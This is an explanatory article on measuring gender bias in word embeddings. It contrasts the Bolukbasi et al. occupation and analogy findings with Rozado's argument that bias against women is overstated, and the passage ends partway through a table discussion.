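# Gender bias in word embeddings: the programmer and engineer finding, and whether bias against women is overstated

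## How word embeddings measure whether a word leans male or female

A word embedding represents words as lists of numbers, called vectors. Software calculates these numbers from large bodies of text, using only which words appear near each other, and programs for tasks such as web search and document classification use them as a rough stand-in for meaning. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that a popular embedding associates prestigious jobs such as programmer with men, and interpreted this as sexism absorbed from the text. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) replied that janitor, plumber, beggar and murderer are also closer to words for men, that positive words are on the whole closer to words for women, and that the concern about bias against women is "perhaps overstated".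 Both papers rely on the same few calculations, and much of the disagreement is about what those calculations can show.

### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

All the embeddings in this dispute start from the idea, known in linguistics as the distributional hypothesis, that words used in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. The three relevant methods for turning those contexts into numbers are word2vec, GloVe and fastText.

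The word2vec method comes from Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, describe two versions of it. One predicts a word from the words around it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. In skip-gram every word gets two vectors, one for when it stands in the middle and one for when it is a neighbour, and both begin as random numbers. The program then moves through the text. For each middle word and each real neighbour it computes a score, the dot product of the two vectors (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), and adjusts the vectors so that the score rises. It also draws a few words at random from the vocabulary and adjusts the vectors so that their scores fall. This second step, negative sampling, comes from a follow-up paper by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues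 (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, and it spares the program from comparing each word with the entire vocabulary. In the notation of Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, each step reduces the quantity

$$\log\left(1+e^{-s(w,c)}\right)+\sum_{n}\log\left(1+e^{s(w,n)}\right)$$

where *s* is the score, *w* the middle word, *c* a real neighbour and *n* runs over the random words.

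Words used in similar ways end up close together as a side effect of training, since the formula has no term for meaning or gender. If *engineer* and *technician* both often appear near *repair*, *design* and *equipment*, training pulls both towards the same neighbour vectors, so they end up pointing in similar directions even if no sentence contains both. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) attributes the method's efficiency partly to this convergence. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives the typical examples of *school* landing near *university* and *lake* near *river*.

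*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) gets similar results by first counting how often each word occurs near each other word across the whole text. It then fits vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a constant for each, is close to the logarithm of their count. Rare pairs carry less weight in the fit because their counts are noisy. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, while for *gas* the ratio is 0.085. The ratio is closer to 1 for *water* (1.36), which is related to both, and *fashion* (0.96), which is related to neither. Ratios far from 1 therefore identify the words that distinguish *ice* from *steam*. GloVe's equations tie each ratio to the difference between two word vectors, so the difference between the vectors for *woman* and *man* roughly records how much more likely every other word is to occur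 near one than near the other.

fastText, which Bojanowski and colleagues developed at Facebook, extends skip-gram to use spelling. A word's vector is the sum of a vector for the whole word and vectors for its letter sequences, each three to six characters long. Markers for the start and end of a word keep the pronoun *her* distinct from the *her* inside *where*. But *businesswoman* still shares several sequences with *woman*, so some of its position comes from spelling alone.

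All three methods produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Once the text is in lower case, *Apple* the company and *apple* the fruit have the same vector. Newer language models compute a new vector for each word in each sentence, but static embeddings are still used. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors on text running into 2024. Their reasons for keeping static embeddings include that they need little computation and are interpretable. The dispute mostly concerns older vectors that anyone can download, such as a word2vec model built from Google News, and GloVe and fastText models built from Common Crawl, a very large scrape of the web.

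Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that counting how often *nurse* appears beside *male* and beside *female* gives the wrong answer about which way the word leans. Writers use *male nurse* several times more often than *female nurse* because they take it for granted that a nurse is female. The vector for *nurse* still lies nearer to *female*, since it depends on all the contexts in which *nurse* appears.

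### Cosine similarity and the gender axis

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two word vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is their dot product divided by their two lengths, so it depends only on direction. Most studies first scale every vector to length one, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. A cosine has no natural unit, so a value of 0.3 means little unless it is compared with another cosine from the same embedding.

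Directions in an embedding also carry information. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues report that subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector closest to *queen*. If the step from *man* to *woman* resembles the step from *king* to *queen*, then the embedding has something like a gender direction, and we can measure how far along it any word lies. Rozado builds this gender axis as follows.

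1. Add up the vectors for some male words, such as *man* and *men*, and scale the sum to length one. This is the average direction of the male words; call it *m*.
2. Do the same with the matching female words to get *f*.
3. Subtract *m* from *f*, which gives an arrow running from male to female.
4. Scale the arrow to length one. This is the gender axis, *g*.
5. Project a word onto the axis by taking the dot product of its vector with *g*.

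The result of step 5 is the word's lean. With the subtraction in this order, a positive number means the word leans female, and a negative number means it leans male.

Here is the whole procedure on four invented vectors of three numbers each (real ones usually have 300). Each has length one.

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with *man* | Cosine with *woman* | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 1.000 | 0.960 | −0.141 |
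| woman | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.960 | 1.000 | +0.141 |
| engineer | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.800 | 0.768 | −0.113 |
| nurse | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.576 | 0.600 | +0.085 |

With one word on each side, each average is that word's vector. *Woman* minus *man* is (−0.20, 0.20, 0.00), which has length 0.283. Scaling it to length one gives the axis (−0.707, 0.707, 0.00). The projection for *engineer* is 0.64 × (−0.707) + 0.48 × 0.707 + 0.60 × 0, or −0.113. The same calculation for *nurse* gives +0.085.

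The cosines in the table are worth a second look. *Engineer* is closer to *woman* (0.768) than *nurse* is (0.600), and it leans male all the same, because it is closer still to *man*. A lean compares the two sides for one word. It does not say how strongly the word has to do with women, or with men, in absolute terms. A line of algebra makes the comparison explicit:

$$\text{lean}(w)=w\cdot g=\frac{\cos(w,f)-\cos(w,m)}{\lVert f-m\rVert}$$

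The denominator is the same for every word, so ranking words by projection gives the same order as ranking them by the difference of two cosines.

Studies usually build the axis from several base pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *daughter* and *son*, because any single pair has quirks. For example, *man* can also be an exclamation, a verb or a word for humanity. Bolukbasi and colleagues take ten pairs, compute the difference within each, and find the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among those differences. The choice of pairs can still affect the result.

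### The Word Embedding Association Test

A second family of measures comes from psychology, where the Implicit Association Test times how quickly people sort words into paired categories and treats faster sorting as a sign of a stronger mental link. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaces reaction times with cosines in its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The test uses two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word's score is its mean cosine with the pleasant words minus its mean cosine with the unpleasant words. The effect size is the average score for flowers minus the average score for insects, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores over all the target words.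 For flowers and insects, the effect size was 1.50, out of a possible maximum of 2.0.

The gender dispute makes more use of a form of WEAT that scores one word at a time. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, write it as

$$ES(w,A,B)=\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

*A* holds eight female words (*female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister*) and *B* holds their eight male counterparts. The numerator is a difference of cosines, much like the one behind the projection. The denominator is the spread of the word's cosines with all sixteen gendered words. A positive result means the word leans female, and a negative result means it leans male. Caliskan and colleagues judge the size of the lean by the thresholds psychologists use for Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the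 gap between two groups: 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Those labels need some care, because the effect size depends on the spread of the cosines as well as the gap between their means. In one invented case, a word has a mean cosine of 0.22 with the female words and 0.20 with the male words, and a spread of 0.02. Its effect size is 1.0, which counts as large. In another, the means are 0.30 and 0.20 and the spread is 0.15. The effect size is 0.67, only medium, although the gap between the means is five times as wide. A large effect size therefore means that the female and male words separate cleanly in their closeness to the target, not that the target lies far from either group. The comparison with psychology is also loose because the "subjects" of the test are words, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress, so an effect size of 0.8 does not measure how much individual writers differ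 from one another.

### One figure for a whole lexicon

Researchers who score individual words can be accused of cherry-picking them, so Rozado scores thousands. The words come from sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words that people have labelled as positive or negative. The main lexicon in Rozado's study, from the Harvard General Inquirer, has 3,623 words, and sixteen others bring the total to 15,635. Some lexicons rate words on a scale instead. The one that Caliskan and colleagues use has human ratings for about 20,000 words, including how pleasant each word is.

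To summarize such a list in one number, a researcher projects every word onto the gender axis and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the projections and the labels. This measures how closely the two rankings agree, and because it uses ranks instead of raw values, a few extreme words cannot dominate the result. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that positive and negative words are spread alike along the axis. If higher projections represent a more female lean, a correlation above zero means that positive words tend to lie further towards the female side. Caliskan and colleagues do a similar calculation using single-word effect sizes instead of projections. Over their full lexicon, the correlations between gender lean and the human ratings are between 0.07 and 0.20 in absolute value.

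What does a correlation of 0.1 amount to? When the labels are simply positive and negative, there is an exact way to translate it. Draw one positive word and one negative word at random. If *p* is the share of positive words in the lexicon and *q* the share of negative ones, and no two words tie on the axis, the chance that the positive word lies further to the female side is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,p\,q}}$$

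Of Rozado's 15,635 words, 9,181 are negative, so *p* is 0.41 and *q* is 0.59. A correlation of 0.1 then gives 0.559, meaning that in about 56 of 100 random pairs of one positive and one negative word, the positive word is the more female. With no correlation the figure would be 50, and with a correlation of 0.2 it would be about 62. The same correlation means slightly less with graded ratings. If both ratings and leans follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.1 puts the more pleasant of two random words further to the female side about 53 times in 100.

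This tendency is real but slight. With a correlation of 0.1, positive and negative words overlap almost entirely in their gender leanings, and many positive words can still lean male and many negative words female. Statistical significance doesn't measure how strong the tendency is, and Rozado notes that the study's very small p-values are due in large part to the size of the lexicon. With 3,623 words, a correlation of 0.1 would arise by chance about twice in a billion tries, and one of 0.05 would be significant at the 0.01 level before correcting for multiple tests. These figures assume that the words are independent observations, which near-synonyms like *terrible* and *horrible* are not.

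### From a lean to a bias

Calling any of these measurements bias is a further claim, and researchers mean different things by it. Bolukbasi and colleagues separate words that are gendered by definition, such as *brother*, from words that are not, such as *nurse*. They accept a lean in *brother*, but say a lean in *nurse* "suggests bias" because they assume the word should be equally far from the male and female sides. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" in the broader sense common in machine learning, for any prior information that a system picks up, and keep "prejudice" for the harmful kind. They write that finding *programmer* closer to *man* than to *woman* suggests a stereotype but is "far from conclusive". Rozado uses the label to match earlier work, but objects to it in the same paper because it covers both an accurate record of who does which job and a slur on a group of people.

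In the invented example above, *engineer* leans −0.113. Whether that is a fault depends on what one thinks the number should be. One view is that it should be zero, and another is that it should match the share of women among engineers. A third is that any number is acceptable as long as nobody is worse off because of it.

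## The case that embeddings are biased against women

Bolukbasi and colleagues think that a word like *nurse* should not lean toward either gender, but they found leanings in a word embedding that match familiar stereotypes of women. They argue that software built on such an embedding would hold women back. Their evidence comes mainly from one large embedding of news text, but other researchers have since found related patterns in children's speech, in two centuries of books and in text from dozens of countries.

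### Occupations in the Google News embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, which has vectors for 3 million words and phrases. They remark that one might have hoped for little stereotyping in this embedding, since many Google News writers are professional journalists. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries and dropped long ones and any with capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. They then projected 327 occupations onto the line from *he* to *she*, a pair they chose because both words are common and have few other meanings.

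The twelve occupations furthest towards *she* were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer and guidance counselor. The twelve furthest towards *he* were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot and boss. Programmer and engineer are on neither list. Words like *businesswoman*, whose spelling indicates gender, were left out. Most of the *she* occupations involve care, clerical work or appearance, while several of the *he* occupations involve command or renown.

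To test whether these leans match stereotypes that people recognize, Bolukbasi and colleagues hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Ten workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgements agreed moderately with the projections, with a rank correlation of 0.51. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, then in a random pair of occupations, the one that the workers consider more female also leans further female in the embedding about two times in three.

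A test in the opposite direction gave a stronger result. Workers named words they associated with stereotypes of women or men, such as *sewing* and *football*, and the researchers kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each sex. Sorting these words by whether they lay closer to *she* or to *he* matched the workers' answers 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With nine other word pairs in place of *she* and *he*, the figure ranged from 75% to 91%. However, these words are probably the easy cases, because they are the examples that come to mind first.

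The occupation leans are also similar in different embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projection in a GloVe embedding of web text, and its ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.81 with the original ranking. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the same two kinds of embedding using another measure and their own list of fifty occupations, and found a correlation of 0.86.

The 327 occupations have an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender axis, which Bolukbasi and colleagues take as confirmation that many of the words have a substantial gender component. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. This is only a rough comparison, because real word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions, but it suggests that the typical occupation leans only modestly toward one gender. The case for bias depends more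 on the consistent pattern of the leans, and on the occupations that lean most, than on the average size.

Gender can also affect how close two words are when neither has an obvious connection to it. On a line from *football* to *softball*, the occupations nearest the softball end include bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. To estimate how much of the similarity between two words *w* and *v* comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues remove the part of each vector that lies along the gender axis, scale what remains to length one, and see how far the similarity falls:

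$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_{\perp}\cdot v_{\perp}}{\lVert w_{\perp}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\perp}\rVert}}{w\cdot v}$$

Here $w_{\perp}$ and $v_{\perp}$ are the vectors without their gender parts. The result for *receptionist* and *softball* is 67%, so two thirds of their similarity disappears when those parts are removed. For *pitcher* and *softball*, which have a real connection, it is −1%. Deleting *he*, *she* and every other gendered word from the vocabulary would still leave *receptionist* close to *softball*.

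### The programmer and homemaker analogy

The best-known result in the paper is the analogy in its title, which is also its most contested. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied analogies systematically by having a program generate them in the form "she is to *x* as he is to *y*". The program scored pairs of words by

$$\cos(\text{she}-\text{he},\;x-y)$$

provided that *x* and *y* were within a distance of 1 of each other, which keeps them related in meaning. A high score means that the step from *y* to *x* runs nearly parallel to the step from *he* to *she*. Ten workers then said whether each of the 150 best pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

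According to the paper, at least five of the ten workers judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*, and at least five judged 29 pairs stereotyped. (The appendix lists 29 pairs with six or more votes for a stereotype and 38 with five or more, so the real cut-off was probably six votes.) All ten workers saw a stereotype in *midwife* and *doctor*, and nine saw one in *registered nurse* and *physician*, *sewing* and *carpentry*, and *housewife* and *shopkeeper*. Other pairs among the 29, such as *cupcakes* and *pizzas*, have less to do with anyone's standing.

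*Homemaker* and *computer programmer* are not among the 150 pairs, because *computer programmer* was too rare to make the cut of 50,000 words. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, trace that analogy to the standard solver for word2vec analogies. Given *man*, *doctor* and *woman*, this solver looks for the word *d* with the highest value of

$$\cos(d,\text{doctor})+\big[\cos(d,\text{woman})-\cos(d,\text{man})\big]$$

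The cosine with *doctor* favours words of similar meaning. The bracket is the difference of cosines used to calculate the lean, so it favours words that lean female. The usual software never returns any of the three words in the question. That makes sense for a puzzle like "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", where a repeated word is always wrong. But when the question is about *doctor*, it excludes *doctor* itself, the only answer that most people would call unbiased.

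Some invented numbers show what follows from this rule.

| Candidate | Cosine with *doctor* | Cosine with *woman* minus cosine with *man* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.80 |
| physician | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 |

*Doctor* has the highest score, but the software skips it and returns *nurse*. If *doctor* leaned slightly female instead and the other numbers stayed the same, the software would still return *nurse*, because the change would affect only the score of *doctor*, which the software is not allowed to return. The answer therefore shows that *nurse* is fairly close to *doctor* and leans female, but it is no evidence that *doctor* leans male.

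Nissim and colleagues changed the software so that it could return an input word as the answer, and ran it on the Google News embedding. The answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" changed from *nurse* to *doctor*. The answer to the title analogy, "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to", changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*.

These new answers do not show that the embedding is neutral. A word has a cosine of 1 with itself, so an input word usually scores higher than any other word. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, allowing the input words reduced the solver's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.21, mostly because it returned the second word of the question, as in "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *king*". The solver therefore gives the unbiased answer almost regardless of the words' gender leans when input words are allowed, though it cannot give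 that answer when they are excluded.

The formula Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for their own list avoids some of this trouble, because the researcher supplies only *she* and *he* and does not pick *doctor* in the hope of getting *nurse*. The formula still cannot pair a word with itself, and its results depend on the vocabulary size and the distance limit. When Nissim and colleagues supplied *man*, *doctor* and *woman* and kept the original distance limit, the answer was *nurse* with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, *midwife* with 50,000 and *gynecologist* with 100,000. With 50,000 words and a limit of 0.8, the answer was *doctors*.

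Researchers also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias that reported "*black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*". Its authors had found this analogy by looking through the list of answers for biased ones. But they had accidentally entered the query backwards, and its actual result was "*caucasian* is to *criminal* as *black* is to *police*".

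The objections to analogies do not affect the occupation lists. The gender lean of *nurse* or *architect* is the dot product of its vector with the gender axis. This calculation does not search for a best match, exclude any answers or limit distance, and its result can be male, female or zero. Even the generated analogies contain some usable information if they are read as comparisons of two projections. The pair *nurse* and *surgeon* can have a positive score only if *nurse* lies further towards *she* than *surgeon* does. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but object to using analogies to detect them.

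### Careers, science and the home

Researchers have also looked for stereotypes beyond occupation words. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan ran three tests of gender stereotypes that psychologists had already run on people. The paper was a revised version of the 2016 draft that introduced the Word Embedding Association Test.

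The career test measures whether eight male names, such as *John* and *Paul*, are relatively closer to words like *executive*, *salary* and *office*, and eight female names, such as *Amy* and *Joan*, to words like *home*, *parents* and *wedding*. The other two tests compare mathematics or science words with arts words, and use terms such as *he*, *brother*, *she* and *sister* instead of names. The researchers took every list from the earlier psychological studies, so they could not choose words to get a particular result. The table gives the effect sizes.

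| Association | People (Implicit Association Test) | GloVe, web text | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The table shows results in the same direction each time, in two embeddings built by different methods from different text. The career result does not mean that the embeddings are more than twice as stereotyped as people, because the "subjects" in an embedding are words.

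The evidence is strongest for career and family. The mathematics test has a p-value of 0.018, calculated by reshuffling the sixteen mathematics and arts words. About 230 of the 12,870 ways to divide them into two groups of eight would produce a larger gap than the real division. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but with so few words, replacing a handful could change the result noticeably.

The researchers replicated every stereotype they tested. They also found that how strongly embeddings associate an occupation word with women correlates with the share of women who do the job. Careful editing does not seem to remove the pattern. According to Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, Caliskan found the same bias in text from Wikipedia, where editors are supposed to use neutral language.

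### Other texts, languages and periods

The Google News and web-scrape corpora are mostly adult writing from recent decades. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, asked whether the stereotypes also appear in what children say, hear, read and watch. They trained fastText embeddings on seven collections of English text, totaling more than 65 million words, and ran the same kind of association test on each. A positive number in the table means the association runs in the stereotyped direction.

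| Text | Women–home, men–work | Women–arts, men–science | Women–reading, men–maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children speaking to parents | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Parents speaking to children | −0.13 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Children's books | 1.05 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Children's films and television | 0.97 | −0.44 | 0.69 |
| Adults' telephone conversations | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| Adults' books | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
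| Adults' films and television | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| All seven combined | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Eighteen of the 21 separate results are in the stereotyped direction. Only seven are statistically significant, since small collections of text give noisy vectors, but all three combined estimates are significant. The link between women and the home is the most consistent. The science stereotype is absent from both collections of film and television scripts. In further studies of more than 600 personality traits and more than 300 occupations, Charlesworth and colleagues again report gender stereotypes in every collection.

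This evidence is limited in two ways. Most of the conversations between parents and children date from 1970 to 1990, and most of the books from before 1923, so the results do not describe current English. The paper's overall effect size, 0.57, is also an average that includes a fourth association, of women with good words and men with bad ones, at 0.53. That association is hard to count as bias against women, though leaving it out hardly changes the average.

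An association test can produce a large number for more than one reason. If female words are much closer to *home* than male words are, the result will be large even when both are equally close to *work*. A strong tie between women and family is a different finding from a weak tie between women and careers, so Charlesworth and colleagues also ran a version that tests each side separately.

In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) measured how strongly each language associates men with careers and women with family, then compared this with its speakers' results on Implicit Association Tests. According to WIA Report's *Does Language Play a Role in Implicit Bias Against Women in STEM* (2020), more than 650,000 people took the test, and the associations in a language strongly predicted those of its speakers. Countries whose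 languages had a weaker link between men and careers also tended to have more women in science and engineering.

If stereotyped language strengthens its speakers' stereotypes, its gender associations do harm even before any software uses them. The study cannot settle whether this happens, because a culture with strong gender roles could produce both the text and the test results. In a release from Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan calls the results correlational but argues that they suggest a causal influence, since the relationship persists under various controls. In the same release, Lewis notes that critics have faulted the Implicit Association Test for low reliability. Although the study tested many people, its comparison between languages has only 25 data points.

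*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (Napp, 2023) is the widest survey by country, using existing embeddings of text from more than 70 countries. It tested the association of men with careers and women with family, and of men with mathematics or science and women with arts. All of these were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries, in both Wikipedia and Common Crawl text. *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction*, which draws on two international surveys of adolescents, reports the same tendency in how much closer words about beauty and physical appearance lie to women than to men, compared with words about talent or strength.

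Napp's result makes it seem less likely that the pattern is left over from poor or traditional societies. It also makes the gender associations harder to interpret. Women in richer countries generally have more legal rights and education, so a stronger stereotype in a country's text does not necessarily mean that women are treated worse there. Napp lists the "gender equality paradox" among the paper's topics, which is the finding that some differences between women and men are larger in more equal countries.

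Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, used embeddings of English books from every decade between 1800 and 2000 to measure how far words for career, family, science and the arts lean towards men. All four associations shrank over the two centuries, but career and science words still leaned male at the end, and family and arts words still leaned female.

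In the books, women's words moved closer to career words and men's words moved closer to family words, while the older links between men and career and between women and family stayed fairly stable. Jones and colleagues think this partly reflects the "second shift", the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for the housework and childcare that many women do after a day of paid work. Software developers can therefore reduce these associations by training on newer text, but they can't remove them that way.

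### From a lean to a harm

Bias in a word embedding affects people only when someone uses the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that researchers were already applying embeddings to web search, résumé parsing and sentiment analysis, and they illustrate the danger with a search engine.

A search engine that uses word embeddings could make women harder to find as computer scientists, in a field where they are already scarce. For example, someone might search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages that differ only in the names. An embedding can improve the search because it places *graduate research assistant* near *PhD student*, so the engine can find pages that use either phrase. But the embedding also places computer science terms closer to male names than to female ones. If two pages differed only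 in the names John and Mary, the engine would rank John's page higher.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this example hypothetical, and they did not test a search engine. It shows why they think software can amplify a bias as well as repeat it. The embedding may separate John and Mary only slightly, but one page must rank above the other, and with everything else equal it would be John's every time. If people read only the top few results, a slight lean in the text becomes a large difference in who gets noticed. Their measure of bias therefore has a strict setting that counts any lean, however small, as full bias. They suggest it for decisions where even a slight preference between candidates would be unacceptable.

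The claim about amplification goes further than the evidence, though. According to the paper's abstract, the widespread use of embeddings "often tends" to amplify bias, but the experiments measure only leans, analogies and similarities inside the embedding. They don't compare the bias in a text with the bias in the decisions of a system trained on it. A real search engine also weighs many other signals, any of which could outweigh a small difference between two first names.

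Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan give an example from Google Translate, a widely used system. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she". When the researchers entered Turkish sentences meaning that someone is a doctor and someone is a nurse, Google Translate produced "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". It did the same from Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. The translations added a stereotype that the original sentences did not contain. The researchers tested only the system's inputs and outputs, so the example does not show that a word embedding was responsible.

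Bolukbasi and colleagues respond to the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, and that society should change instead. They argue that computer systems are part of society, and that less biased systems could help in a small way to reduce bias elsewhere. They concede that the association of *computer programmer* with men might be a useful statistic in some applications. But they say that even associating women with a flattering word like *attractive* can do harm if it weakens their association with *professional*. Because embeddings risk amplifying bias, the researchers recommend erring on the side of neutrality and using embeddings from which they have removed the gender component of words like *nurse* and *programmer*.

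## The case that this bias is overstated

David Rozado, then at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, thinks the occupations Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are too narrow a basis for judging a whole embedding. In a 2020 *PLOS ONE* paper, he projected thousands of positive and negative words onto gender axes in seven embeddings. On most axes, positive words leaned slightly female and negative words slightly male, the reverse of what one would expect if embeddings generally portrayed women badly.

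### A survey of 28 papers

Rozado began by searching four academic databases on April 26, 2019, for *word embeddings bias* and *word vectors bias*. He kept the 28 papers whose abstracts clearly dealt with bias in word embeddings, then read the abstracts and introductions to see which kinds of bias each paper mentioned.

Twenty-six of the 28 papers mentioned gender bias, and 15 mentioned racial or ethnic bias. About a tenth mentioned other kinds, such as age or religion, and none discussed political or sexual orientation. Of the 26 papers on gender, 19 specifically described bias that harms women, and none discussed possible bias that harms men.

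These counts measure attention and don't show that the 19 papers were wrong. They may also miss papers that reported an unflattering association with men only in the results section, because they come from a reading of abstracts and introductions. Still, Rozado has a point about how research accumulates, because if nobody tests whether embeddings are biased against men, nobody will report that bias even if it exists.

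### Seven embeddings and five gender axes

Rozado used seven pretrained embeddings that anyone can download: the word2vec model built from Google News, four GloVe models and two fastText models. Their training texts range from six billion words of Wikipedia and newswire to 840 billion words of web pages. One of the GloVe models was trained on two billion tweets.

*Algorithmic Bias and the Biases of the Bias Catchers* (Rozado, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, lists five gender axes: men to women, male relatives to female relatives (*father* and *son* to *mother* and *daughter*), boys to girls, masculinity to femininity, and 200 male first names to 200 female ones. These axes may give different results. People write about *femininity*, *mothers* and *Mary* in different kinds of text, so the three words can have quite different neighbours even though they all relate to women.

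Rozado took the main set of words to project from the Harvard General Inquirer lexicon. It has 4,206 labels, but some words have more than one label because they have several senses. *Fun* is positive when it means enjoyment and negative in *making fun*. He gave each of these words the label of its most common sense, which left 3,623 words. The vector for *fun* still reflects both senses, so the results contain some noise that no choice of label can remove.

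Before testing any group of people, Rozado tried the method on four axes whose good and bad ends are not in dispute: death to life, disease to health, dictatorship to democracy, and malevolent to respectable historical figures. In the Google News embedding, positive words lay further towards the good end of all four. The method can therefore tell a good end from a bad one when an axis has them, but the check is less useful for interpreting a small correlation on an axis whose ends are women and men.

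A second check tested how much the results depended on the words chosen for the ends of each axis, a choice Rozado concedes was not systematic. He removed a random quarter of the words, rebuilt the axis from the rest and reran the test, repeating this 500 times. He then did the same with half and with three quarters of the words removed. Removing a quarter hardly changed the average correlations. Removing half or three quarters often made them smaller but rarely reversed their direction, and axes made of many first names held up well even after losing three quarters of them.

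This makes it unlikely that the results depend on one odd word. But an average over 500 runs can hide large differences between runs, and removing words from a list does not show what would happen with a list someone else drew up. The five gender axes are a better guide to that, and they do differ.

### How large the correlations are

The 2019 version gives a correlation for each axis in each embedding. In the table, a positive number means positive words in the Harvard lexicon lie further towards the female end of the axis. These are Pearson correlations, which use the projections themselves, while the 2020 paper uses Spearman's rank correlation. Rozado reports the two methods give similar results.

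| Embedding | Men to women | Male to female relatives | Boys to girls | Masculine to feminine | Male to female names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl (42 billion words) | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
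| GloVe, Common Crawl (840 billion words) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| fastText, Common Crawl | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

All 28 correlations are positive when first names are left out. Rozado calls the association mild, and that seems right. The average correlation of 0.19 on the axis from men to women means that if you pick a positive and a negative word at random, the positive word is closer to the female end about 61 times in 100. On the axis of relatives, the figure is about 56.

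Five of the 28 correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. They are the four from Twitter and the one for relatives in the Google News embedding. The 2020 paper tests for significance at the 0.01 level with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests. The 2019 version has 21 axes (most of them about race, religion, politics and so on) and seven embeddings, or 147 tests. With that many tests and 3,623 words, a correlation has to reach about 0.066 to be significant.

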